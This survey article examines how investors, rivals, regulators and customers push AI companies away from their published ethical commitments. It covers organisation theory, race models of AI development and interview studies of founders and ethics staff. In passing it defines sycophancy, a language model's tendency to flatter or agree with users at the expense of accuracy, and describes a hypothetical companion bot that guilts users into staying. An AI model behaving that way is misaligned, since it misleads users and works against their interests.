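# Social and economic pressures that push AI design teams away from their stated ethical goals

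## What counts as pressure, and when it is counterproductive

Companies that develop artificial intelligence publish ethical commitments, such as to test a system for dangerous behaviour before release or to keep users' conversations private. They also need money, computers, customers and government permission, and the people who supply these often want things that conflict with the commitments. Organisation theorists have studied such conflicts since the 1970s. Research on AI companies is far more recent and borrows much of its vocabulary from that work.

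A stated ethical goal is a commitment to something such as safety, fairness or honesty that an organisation has published or formally adopted, so that others can hold the organisation to it. The term does not cover an engineer's private convictions.

A hypothetical firm builds a companion chatbot, a program people talk to for company, and promises on its website not to encourage users to become emotionally dependent on it. An investor wants higher retention, meaning more users still active after some months. A phone maker that has agreed to distribute the app wants to launch it before the firm has finished testing whether users become dependent. A government ministry wants access to users' conversations. The users want more flattery, and some leave for rival apps when the bot disagrees with them.

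### Who decides, and what they need from others

An AI design team consists of the people who decide what a system is for, how to train and test it, and when to release it. It includes researchers, engineers and product managers, who rarely hold equal power. In the companion firm, a researcher runs the dependence tests, a product manager proposes the launch date, and the chief executive can overrule both. Decision authority is the power to change, delay or stop a project. Ethics staff often lack this authority and can only comment. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examined public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and found that ethics bodies often had advisory or consultative roles.

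Even a chief executive with full authority over the launch depends on outsiders for most of what makes it possible. Investors supply capital, cloud companies rent out computing power, and phone makers and app stores control distribution. Large customers bring contracts, ordinary users bring subscriptions, and governments can grant or refuse legal permission to operate. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argued that whoever controls a resource an organisation needs has some power over what the organisation does. This is the central idea of what is now called resource dependence theory. They supported it with two studies. In one, Israeli managers said how much return they would give up to invest in a development area the government had created, and those whose firms sold more to the government would give up more. In the other, American defence contractors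 that depended more heavily on the government replied more positively to women looking for jobs, as affirmative action law required.

Young firms are the most exposed to pressure. Winecoff and Watkins (2022) chose early-stage AI startups for the interviews in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* because these firms face many threats to their survival and so depend heavily on other organisations.

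Pressure is a demand from someone who can withhold something the team or its employer needs, such as money, staff, a licence or public approval. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, whether or not they have such leverage. For example, the parents of a lonely teenager who talks to the companion bot every night are stakeholders with a great deal at risk, but they can put almost no pressure on the firm.

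*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) sorts the pressures on AI developers by origin: the state, the market, communities and professions. Rivals fit this scheme a little awkwardly because they seldom demand anything, but their products change what investors and users demand and give managers something to copy. Raynard, Johnson and Greenwood (2014), in *Institutional Theory and Strategic Management*, describe research on Portuguese banks that imitated respected competitors and opened branches in unattractive places, at a cost to their own profits. Because nobody had asked the banks to do this, such imitation falls outside the definition of pressure, though it can be hard for outsiders to tell the two apart.

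### Telling pressure from information and argument

Suppose the phone maker gives the firm sales figures which suggest that many buyers will be under eighteen. This is information, and the firm can ignore it without losing anything the phone maker controls. If the phone maker adds that it will drop the app unless the launch moves forward, it is applying pressure. A single message can both inform and apply pressure. For example, a user who cancels and explains why teaches the team something about the product and also takes away a subscription.

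Disagreement about ethics is also distinct from pressure. A psychiatrist might write to the firm to argue that some dependence does a housebound person more good than harm. The psychiatrist is contesting the goal itself and has no leverage. If the argument convinces the firm, and the firm openly rewrites its promise and gives its reasons, the change is not a result of pressure. The investor could make the same argument, and it would be just as good, but the firm would then have trouble knowing whether it had been moved by the reasoning or the money.

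Some pressure helps teams keep to their ethical goals. If an app store refused to list companion bots whose makers had not published a test for user dependence, the researcher who runs the tests could give the chief executive a commercial reason to finish them. Pfeffer and Salancik's defence contractors seem to be a real example, since those that depended more on the government were also more willing to comply with equal employment law.

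Pressure is counterproductive when it makes a team less likely to meet its stated ethical goals, regardless of who applies it or why. Suppose a team wants to keep users from becoming dependent on its chatbot. A well-meaning charity might threaten a public campaign unless the team prevents the bot from ever ending a conversation with a lonely person, which could easily make users more dependent. An investor's demand for retention does no harm if the team meets it by fixing crashes, but it is counterproductive if the team meets it by making users feel guilty for logging off. Users' taste for flattery is probably counterproductive too, because people can easily come to rely on a bot that always agrees with them. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

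One practical reason to leave the source of a pressure out of the test is that people do not reliably reason the way their sector would suggest. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) reports on an executive at a large international technology company who made some choices for the sake of social good, and on an academic who weighed projects by cost-effectiveness. Two respondents prove little about how common this is, but they do show that a pressure can be commercial without being counterproductive.

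### What the test cannot settle

Handing over conversations to the ministry would alarm most users, but it would not obviously make anyone more dependent on a chatbot, and the firm has promised nothing about privacy. By the test, then, the ministry's demand is not counterproductive. If the firm's website promised confidentiality, the same demand would be counterproductive. The test therefore gives no protection to interests that a company never promised to respect, and fewer pressures count as counterproductive for a company that promises little.

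A stated goal can also be a bad one. If the firm's engineers read "do not encourage dependence" so strictly that the bot responds coldly to a user in distress, pressure to relax the rule would count as counterproductive but might still be right. Whether a goal should be kept is an ethical question that people have to argue on its merits. The same holds when a demand serves one goal, such as honesty, at the expense of another, such as kindness.

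Vagueness is a different problem. The firm has not said what "encourage" means or how many hours a day amount to dependence, so almost any conduct could pass. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations blur their goals in this way. For example, hospitals undertake to treat patients, not to cure them. A firm under pressure could also pass the test by quietly changing or deleting its promise, so the sensible baseline is the wording in place when the pressure began.

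### Five ways to respond

Firms can respond differently to the same pressure. In 1991 the organisation theorist Christine Oliver proposed that organisations respond to outside pressure in five ways, from passive compliance to active resistance. The definitions in the table follow the summaries in Gutiérrez Rincón, in *Beyond the internal dynamics of organizational responses to conflicting institutional demands*, and in Winecoff and Watkins. The last column gives an example of each response to the investor who wants retention.

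| Response | What the organisation does | The companion firm |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Conforms to the demand | Makes retention the team's main target and has the bot plead with users to stay |
| Compromise | Conforms in part, by balancing or bargaining | Accepts a retention target that leaves out anyone who already chats for three hours a day |
| Avoidance | Escapes the need to conform, or disguises that it has not | Shows the investor a retention plan while the team carries on as before |
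| Defiance | Openly rejects the demand | Refuses in writing and risks losing the next round of funding |
| Manipulation | Tries to change or control the demand itself | Persuades the investor to judge the firm by users' wellbeing instead |

Compliance and resistance in this scheme describe how a firm responds to an outside demand. Defying the investor may protect the firm's promise, but defying an app store that requires dependence tests would break it. Avoidance is especially hard to judge, because a firm can use the same technique to hide its restraint from an investor or its lapses from a regulator.

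Oliver also tried to predict which response an organisation would choose. Gutiérrez Rincón lists five factors: the cause of the pressure (what the demand is meant to achieve), the constituents who exert it, its content, the means of control behind it, and the surrounding context. In Winecoff and Watkins's summary of the predictions, organisations comply more readily when they expect to gain from it, and resist more when stakeholders want incompatible things or the demand conflicts with the organisation's own goals. Legal coercion provokes more resistance than diffuse norms that organisations adopt voluntarily. If that is right, the companion firm is likely to resist the ministry's order more than the industry's general drift towards flattering bots, which no one has ordered and which brings in subscribers.

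The scheme treats an organisation as a single decision-maker. Gutiérrez Rincón discusses a later model by Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos, in which the response depends partly on whether each side of a conflict has someone inside the organisation to represent it. For example, a companion firm with a clinical psychologist on the design team may respond to the investor differently from one without. The addition is plausible, but Gutiérrez Rincón notes that nobody had shown the predictive power of the complete model.

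### Decoupling, ethics washing and ethics suppression

Avoidance often takes the form that Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, which means keeping formal policies or public language separate from what people do day to day. In their account, outsiders trust and fund organisations that have the expected structures, so organisations adopt these structures whether or not they help with the work. Following them to the letter would then get in the way of the work. An organisation could refuse the structures and lose support, or admit that they do not fit and lose its legitimacy. It could also promise reform, but that concedes that the present arrangement is faulty. Decoupling is more comfortable than any of these. The organisation keeps the policy, staff do what the day requires, and managers inspect lightly because a close inspection would reveal the gap. Outsiders often cooperate by not inspecting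 closely either.

Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as cheating. They wrote that the confidence holding such an organisation together is "in no way fraudulent", and people who believe in the policy may work harder to get good results. They declined to say whether decoupled organisations serve society better or worse overall.

Scholars of AI ethics have adopted this idea. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a technology company's public commitments and official ethics structures signal to outsiders that it has adapted to their concerns. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes ethics workers within these structures who try to reconnect policy with practice and refuse to be "ceremonial props".

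Ethics washing means using ethical language or structures mainly to look responsible, without changing conduct, a definition Frimpong takes from the legal scholar Elettra Bietti. Participation-washing is the equivalent abuse of consultation, in which an organisation presents it as shared control although those consulted could not change anything important. Ethics suppression, Frimpong's own term, is a state in which ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. It does not require insincerity. Reviews can become ineffective because the schedule leaves no time for them, the reviewers cannot take an objection to anyone with authority, or responsibility is spread so widely that no one is accountable for the decision.

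In the companion firm, the engineers might reward the bot for longer conversations while the promise about dependence stays on the website. This is decoupling, and it could happen just because two departments never talk. If the founders wrote the promise to calm a journalist and never meant to act on it, they were ethics washing. If they meant it and hired a wellbeing reviewer, but the reviewer sees each new version two days before launch and has never managed to delay one, Frimpong would call that ethics suppression. Ethics suppression is nearly a special case of decoupling, and one firm can show all three at once. The separate names are still useful because the remedies differ, since replacing insincere founders would not give a reviewer the power to stop a launch.

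### Kinds of evidence, and the problem of cause

Calling pressure counterproductive means claiming that the team would have done better without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose the companion firm launched before finishing its tests. The phone maker had asked for the early date, but the firm was also short of cash, a rival had just released a similar bot, and the chief executive may never have cared much about the tests. An outsider couldn't tell from the launch which of these was decisive.

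Researchers have studied these pressures in several ways. Some use formal models to work out what well-meaning teams would do under stated assumptions. These models can show that pressure would be enough to cause a lapse, but not that it did so in any actual company. Interviews and surveys collect insiders' explanations of their own conduct. Insiders know things that outsiders do not, but they may also be mistaken or protecting themselves. Experimenters can vary the pressure while holding everything else constant, though usually with far less at stake than in a real launch. Documented cases involve real stakes but lack a comparison in which only the pressure differs. Other evidence comes from studies of stakeholder engagement, the organised contact through which outsiders inform or influence a team's decisions, and from records of how particular safeguards have fared.

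Correlations also need careful interpretation. Pfeffer and Salancik's contractors may have grown more cooperative because they depended on the government, or the government may have preferred to buy from firms that were already cooperative. Frimpong chose all four companies because they faced strong competition and had known controversies over governance, so the study has no company facing weaker competition to compare them with. Frimpong also worked alone and relied on public sources, which, Frimpong acknowledges, don't show internal decisions. For the companion firm, the best evidence would be a test plan from before the phone maker's call, a shorter one from after it, and anything the chief executive wrote in between.

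## Formal models of why well-meaning teams give way

Formal models avoid the difficulty of showing what caused a team's choices, because the modeller can remove the pressure, recalculate the choices and compare. This can identify which facts the outcome depends on, even without data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that models of competition between AI developers apply to real development only as far as their assumptions hold.

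### The developer's dilemma

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, describe developers who discover that their hiring tool discriminates against minorities, and that correcting this may make it perform worse. The developers tell their managers, who are indifferent and may even threaten to replace them. The researchers based this example on developers who had approached them at conferences, often to ask whether to risk their jobs over such a problem. In their account, society wants ethical AI, while the company wants to make a profit and survive. As a member of society, the developer also wants ethical AI, but cares more about keeping the job.

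They give no payoffs, but a simple inequality can describe the developer's choice. Let J be how bad losing the job would be for the developer, V the value the developer puts on preventing the harm, and q the chance that refusing would prevent it. The developer refuses only if q × V is greater than J. (This leaves out the satisfaction of not having taken part, which matters a lot to some people.) A conscientious developer has a large V, but q is close to zero if the company can easily hire someone else to finish the work. Refusing would then mean losing the job with little chance of preventing the harm. If every qualified developer refused, the company could not build the tool, but each may keep working because they expect the others to, and then the tool is released.

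The inequality also suggests that the dilemma is not the same for everyone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) mentions the ever-growing pay packages that leading AI companies use to attract talent. A researcher whom rivals are trying to hire is hard to replace and can find another job, but high pay also gives that researcher more to lose.

Strümke and colleagues propose a binding professional code like that of medicine. A doctor can refuse to break the code without fear of punishment, and the employer would struggle to find another doctor willing to break it. In the inequality, a code lowers J and raises q. They add that companies face the same dilemma, since being the only ethical one would put any company at too great a disadvantage. They argue that solving the dilemma for developers would also solve it for companies, because a company cannot build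 unethical products without willing developers. This seems too optimistic, because nearly everyone able to write the software would have to accept the code and interpret it the same way, and programmers, unlike doctors, do not need a licence. Strümke and colleagues do accept that legal regulation is also necessary.

### Paying for speed when nobody can measure care

Managers can also drain care from a project without threatening anyone. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One version of their model makes these assumptions:

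- The worker divides attention between two tasks, and an hour on one is as tiring as an hour on the other.
- The worker likes working up to a point, will do that much for a flat wage, and is willing to split the time as the employer asks.
- The employer can measure results in one task only, and can pay a bonus in proportion to them.
- The unmeasured task is essential, so that the job is worth nothing if the worker neglects it completely.

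The best bonus is then zero. With any positive bonus, an hour on the measured task pays more than an hour on the other, so the worker moves all their attention to the measured task and the job becomes worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can more easily specify and check quality.

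At the firm that makes the companion chatbot, everyone can see whether the engineers met the launch date. Few people can tell how carefully they tested for user dependence, because nobody can count the problems that better testing would have found. A bonus for launching early would therefore draw the engineers' attention away from testing, even if the chief executive wanted both and the engineers wished users no harm.

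Real engineers would probably not abandon testing altogether, because that result depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes for the worker. If careful testing also made the code quicker to finish, a bonus for speed could encourage testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when the tasks complement each other.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered dividing the work between two people. They found that the employer does best to give one person the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other the easiest, and to offer strong bonuses only to the second. For an AI company, this suggests a separate testing team on flat salaries. They point out that a split may be impossible where one worker decides both how fast and how carefully to work. Their model covers how effort is allocated, but not who has the authority to make decisions. A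 testing team that cannot delay a launch would be no better placed than the companion firm's wellbeing reviewer, however well designed its salaries.

The employer in this model wants employees to take care. But if the harm falls on people who cannot make the company pay for it, an employer may not mind that a bonus makes employees less careful, and competition can give it good reasons not to mind.

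### Two firms and a market worth 100

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100. Each can test its product carefully, which costs 10, or rush. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it takes 70. Let h be the harm that a rushing firm itself pays for through lawsuits, fines or lost trust. The table shows what either firm earns, given its own choice and the other's.

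| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 − 10 = 40 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Firm rushes | 70 − h | 50 − h |

Rushing changes the firm's earnings from 40 to 70 − h if its rival is careful, and from 20 to 50 − h if its rival also rushes. In both cases the firm gains 30 − h, because it saves 10 on tests and makes 20 in extra sales but pays h for harm. It therefore rushes whenever h is below 30, whatever it expects its rival to do.

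If h is below 10, both firms rush, and each earns more than the 40 it would get if both were careful. Only outsiders lose, because they bear whatever harm the firms do not pay for. Talks between the firms would not change this, since neither wants both to be careful.

When h is between 10 and 30, both firms still rush, but both would prefer that they both take care. At h = 20, for example, each earns 30 but would earn 40 if both were careful. Managers in this range can publish a sincere promise to test, then break it and regret doing so. When h is above 30, each firm is careful even without a promise.

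A firm whose managers dislike harming people behaves as though h were higher. But if h is 20 and their dislike adds 5, the total of 25 is still too low to make the firm test. If only one firm has an effective h above 30, it tests and earns 20, while its rival earns more and takes 70% of the market. The fear of being the only one to hold back was also a factor in Anthropic's 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks.

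### Liability, reputation and the race to the top

Courts can raise h. Suppose a rushed product does harm worth 60 and the firm pays for a third of it. Then h is 20 and both firms rush. If courts made the firm pay for more than half, both would test. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) similarly argues that drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market already make them bear much of the cost of an unsafe drug.

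Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, doubted that these mechanisms were strong enough for AI. Many of its harms fall on people who are not customers. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that a court could not easily attribute them to one company. A disaster might cost more than the company or its insurer could pay. Managers also act on their estimate of h, which will be too low if the company is overconfident about its product.

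Reputation can affect h, but it can also change how customers divide the market. Suppose customers can tell which product its maker has tested, and most prefer it, so that a firm that rushes alone takes only 40. Against a careful rival, a firm now earns 40 − h by rushing and 40 by testing. Against a rushing rival, it earns 50 − h by rushing and 60 − 10 = 50 by testing. Both firms therefore test as long as h is above zero. This is the theoretical case for a "race to the top", in which a careful developer wins business and its rivals have to copy it. Strümke and colleagues concede that ethical development is sometimes a competitive advantage, but add that in other cases it is clearly a disadvantage.

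*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the idea some support. It models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. A firm that makes its product safer has fewer accidents to pay for, so it can sell more and take business from the others. Firms ignore the losses they cause their competitors, so they generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider may invest too little because its safety work benefits every firm and it recovers only part of the gain in fees.

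Tsoy's result covers smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. The model assumes that firms already pay for their accidents and that training for safety doesn't delay them relative to rivals. These assumptions fit Tsoy's own example, competing travel agencies that use customer-service chatbots, much better than they fit laboratories racing to release the most capable model.

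A race to the top also needs customers who can recognise safety and want it. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge for themselves. Users of a companion chatbot, however, may notice at once which bot flatters them, and some will choose it for that reason.

### Cooperation between rivals

Askell and colleagues treat the range between 10 and 30 as a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. In their version, a firm is careful if

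p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where p is the probability that the rival will be careful. The letters stand for what the firm earns if both are careful (a), if it is careful alone (b), if it rushes alone (c) and if both rush (d). Five things therefore favour cooperation: more trust, larger gains from joint care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from rushing alone, and a worse result when everybody rushes.

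With the numbers from the example, p cancels out and the condition becomes h > 30. In a single round, trust alone doesn't help, since a firm that fully trusts its rival to test will still rush to get ahead of it.

The outcome can change if the firms compete over many generations of products and each will rush forever once the other does. At h = 20, a firm that breaks the arrangement earns 10 more in that round and 10 less in every later one, so it does better to keep testing if it values money in the next round at least half as much as money now. At h = 12, that threshold rises to 90%, so firms that only slightly prefer joint care must be very patient to sustain it. Askell and colleagues think one-shot examples are too pessimistic for this reason. They also admit that their analysis simplifies, because real companies can be careful to different degrees, can cut corners without meaning to,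 and may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping its word.

Laboratories could also reduce the cost of testing by sharing the work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* recommends that they coordinate on safety research. If sharing cut the cost from 10 to 5, firms would test voluntarily once h reached 25, instead of 30. Even if tests were free, both firms would rush when h was below 20, because a firm that tested alone would still lose sales while testing.

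### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of rivalry in AI, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

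A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, though no team in the model wants a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that slightly lowers its safety improves its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ. It also slightly raises the risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(e × n), and if this is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by taking risks.

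Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, meaning capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
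| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams in this model are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its safety margin. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

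The effect of extra teams can also reverse. If teams know only their own capability, enmity is 1 and μ is 10, the formulas give a chance of disaster of about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Lower enmity always reduces the chance of disaster. For five teams that know no team's capability, including their own, with μ at 2, halving enmity reduces it from 60% to 20%. In 2018, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. The pledge, which Askell and colleagues quote, can be read as a promise of low enmity.

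The model's results depend heavily on how much a team gains by coming first. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that the AI race may never end. They say their own analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which being early is at least moderately valuable.

### Races in which firms can respond

Several models from 2025 and 2026 let competitors choose more than once. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a theoretical analysis of a two-company game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reuses the game and describes its rules. In each round, a company that chooses Safe advances 1 step, while one that chooses Unsafe advances 1.5 steps but becomes more likely to suffer a setback. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader takes a large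 prize.

The analysis compares companies that are always safe with companies that are always unsafe. If constant unsafe development carries less than about a 51.5% risk of a ruinous setback, the only stable outcome is for both companies to be unsafe. Above about 92%, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. In between, either outcome is stable because each company does best to copy the other, so trust matters in this range, unlike in the single-round example above. The payoffs also imply that both companies would be better off if both were safe once the risk passes about 13%. Between about 13% and 51.5%, then, racing is the only stable outcome even though it leaves both worse off.

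In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop their capabilities, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

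When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, a permanent race is not stable, because at least one firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This small difference is enough to make the leader race, although both firms would earn more if both held back.

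Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. If a firm can hide a new model for some time before deploying it, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and at intermediate risk a long enough delay makes restraint impossible to sustain. The conclusions differ because each team in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model chooses its safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only affect how much risk it takes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond later, so they can also deter each other if they can see what the other is doing. Whether laboratories should disclose their progress therefore depends partly on whether other laboratories would have time to react.

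*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for profits, the risk that a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement between rivals might ease the contest, but it would not reduce a firm's impatience. The paper also describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, much as extra teams usually raise the danger in the 2013 model.

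These models leave out a good deal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and takes the rate at which they learn about safety as given. Fudenberg and Koh also take the pace of safety progress as given, so the firms in their model can be too hasty but cannot underfund their own safety research, which is one of the main worries about real companies.

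### Outside incentives and researchers' own motives

All of these models treat motives as fixed, so a fine or a rule changes only the payoffs. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, argued without equations that outside measures can also change what researchers want. Baum distinguishes extrinsic measures, which push researchers towards beneficial designs even if they do not want them, from intrinsic measures, which encourage researchers to want them. Extrinsic measures can be constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or incentives, which reward or penalise them. Intrinsic measures include building social norms, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, and stigmatising harmful work.

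How people react to a constraint can determine whether it works. Baum notes that laws requiring owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although officials rarely enforce them. But a constitutional ban on burning the American flag might lead more people to burn it, because burning it would become a protest against repression.

Suppose the companion firm's engineers choose to spend twenty hours testing each version for user dependence, and a regulator then requires twelve documented hours. If the engineers resent the rule, or take it as a statement of how much testing is enough, they may cut their testing to twelve hours. A second firm that used to test for two hours would now test for twelve. A regulator who looked only at compliance would miss the drop in testing at the first firm.

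The mechanism is plausible, but Baum had little research on AI developers to draw on and took examples from other fields, such as environmental protection. The flag example is a prediction about a ban that does not exist. A rule can also strengthen the motive behind it if people learn from it that their neighbours share their standards, as seems to happen with the dog laws.

Askell and colleagues treat companies as driven solely by profit in order to study a bad case. They do not believe this assumption, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. If managers come to believe that every rival will rush, their p falls, and in any game where trust matters they become more likely to rush themselves. Predicting how a particular team would respond to a rule or a rival therefore requires knowing what its members wanted, and what they expected of others, before the pressure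 began.

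## What practitioners and investors report

Several researchers have interviewed startup founders and corporate ethics staff about what design teams wanted and what got in their way, and a few organisations have surveyed investors in AI companies.

### Founders who need money

Founders of young companies deal directly with investors and clients, so they feel outside demands first. Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 American startups in the early stages of raising money. Seven worked in healthcare, six in business analytics and five in fitness and wellness. The researchers found them through online groups, direct messages and personal contacts, and asked about their technology, funding and the ethical implications of their companies.

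The founders described a conflict between science, which rewards careful methods and modest claims, and the startup world, which rewards speed and large promises. Many dismissed "AI" as a marketing word with no exact meaning. They complained about competitors who used it without serious technology behind it, then admitted to using it in much the same way. One founder thought the label worked because investors hate to miss a deal, and a junior employee at an investment firm does not want to be the person who turned down the next Lyft.

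One founder said that the company had to show an accuracy figure of at least 90%, and would switch from top-3 to top-5 accuracy if necessary, because people looked for a 9 and didn't ask what the figure measured. For a program that names the object in a photograph, top-3 accuracy is how often the right answer is among its three best guesses, and top-5 accuracy is how often it is among its five best. The top-5 figure is never lower than the top-3 figure, so the switch can make the program look better without improving it.

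Another founder's company used varied data so that its system would work well on cases it had not seen before. This lowered the system's accuracy figures and made the company look worse than competitors that used less realistic data.

Winecoff and Watkins concluded that founders mostly changed how they talked, not how they worked, which would count as avoidance in Oliver's scheme. The founders described careful data selection, tests suited to the task and, in one case, independent checks by academics. These accounts may be true, but the researchers had only the founders' word for them, and founders have an obvious reason to tell university researchers that the exaggeration stops at the sales pitch. Even if it does, a client who buys a system because of a flattering figure may rely too much on that system.

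Ethics in the usual sense got less attention than scientific rigour. A few founders had designed their algorithms to work equally well for different demographic groups, and several thought fairness had market value because their clients and users were diverse. Others considered race irrelevant to their product, or thought racial bias was a priority only in fields such as healthcare and finance. Four hoped to build their values into the product or business later but had made little progress so far.

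Founders could also turn down investors and clients. One ended talks with an investor who did not share her plan to take the company public. Another had turned down client requests that made the team uncomfortable, and was looking for investors who would accept lower sales for the sake of the same values. Six were wary of venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies in the hope of very high returns. One of the six had worked at a startup that needed to grow slowly, but its investors wanted publicity so that they could raise the next round of money at a higher valuation. Five had turned to crowdfunding, which raises money from many small investors who have little direct control.

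Resource dependence theory would predict that founders with other sources of money find it easier to refuse an investor, and the interviews fit this. One founder called it a luxury to be able to decline money. Winecoff and Watkins point out that Black, Latino and female founders raise less money on average, so they probably have fewer investors to choose from.

Most founders endorsed privacy law, which matched their own values. Those who discussed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, mostly found its process slow, costly and unpredictable. One said the process contributed to her company's decision to move from AI products she believed could save lives to a more profitable but less useful one. If she was right, a process intended to protect patients pushed the company away from its own aims, though it may also have kept bad products off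 the market. Another founder noted that customers trusted FDA approval more than statistics, so approval could also reward a company for careful work.

Winecoff and Watkins do not claim that their sample represents AI entrepreneurs in general. They also say they stopped while interviews were still producing new material on their themes.

### Ethics staff who cannot insist

Larger companies often employ people to work on ethics full time. Sanna Ali and colleagues studied such people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Ali interviewed 25 technology employees, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, according to *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), a summary by Stanford HAI, the university institute that partly funded the research. The interviewees' employers had between 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff.

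These companies had published principles, but their ethics staff often had no power to require a review. They had to win over product managers one at a time, so they worked closely with some teams and not at all with others. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to sell their services inside their own company.

The arrangement also puts them at personal risk, because an employee who raises a problem uninvited seems confrontational, even though raising the same problem in a compulsory check would be part of the job. Ali and colleagues found that the risks may be worse for employees from marginalised backgrounds, who are often the people fairness work is supposed to help.

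For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people between February and July 2023. All were based in the United States and did similar work across eight companies. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that mainly serve other businesses.

These employees had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely disrupts anyone's plans, but fixing it may mean removing a feature, and the product team has the final say on that. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team saw this function as a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

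Not everyone objected to this division of power. One interviewee was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because they also had to consider cost and the benefits to users. This view is defensible, since ethics staff can be wrong and a company where they won every argument might release very little.

The position of ethics staff also depended on the company's finances. Several interviewees lost their jobs, some before the study began and some after their interviews. At one company, a volunteer informally took over some of the work of a senior ethics employee who had been laid off. When money was tight, product teams that had been willing to cooperate sometimes stopped, and the remaining ethics staff scaled back their plans.

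Ethics staff learned to ask for changes they could get. Their most effective argument was that the law required a change. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule any number of unhappy executives. Ethics staff could also present a problem as a product defect, especially if it affected many users. During elections and public scandals, they could make changes that product teams would normally have resisted, and some of these changes lasted. Pressure from regulators and the press therefore helped these teams keep to their goals.

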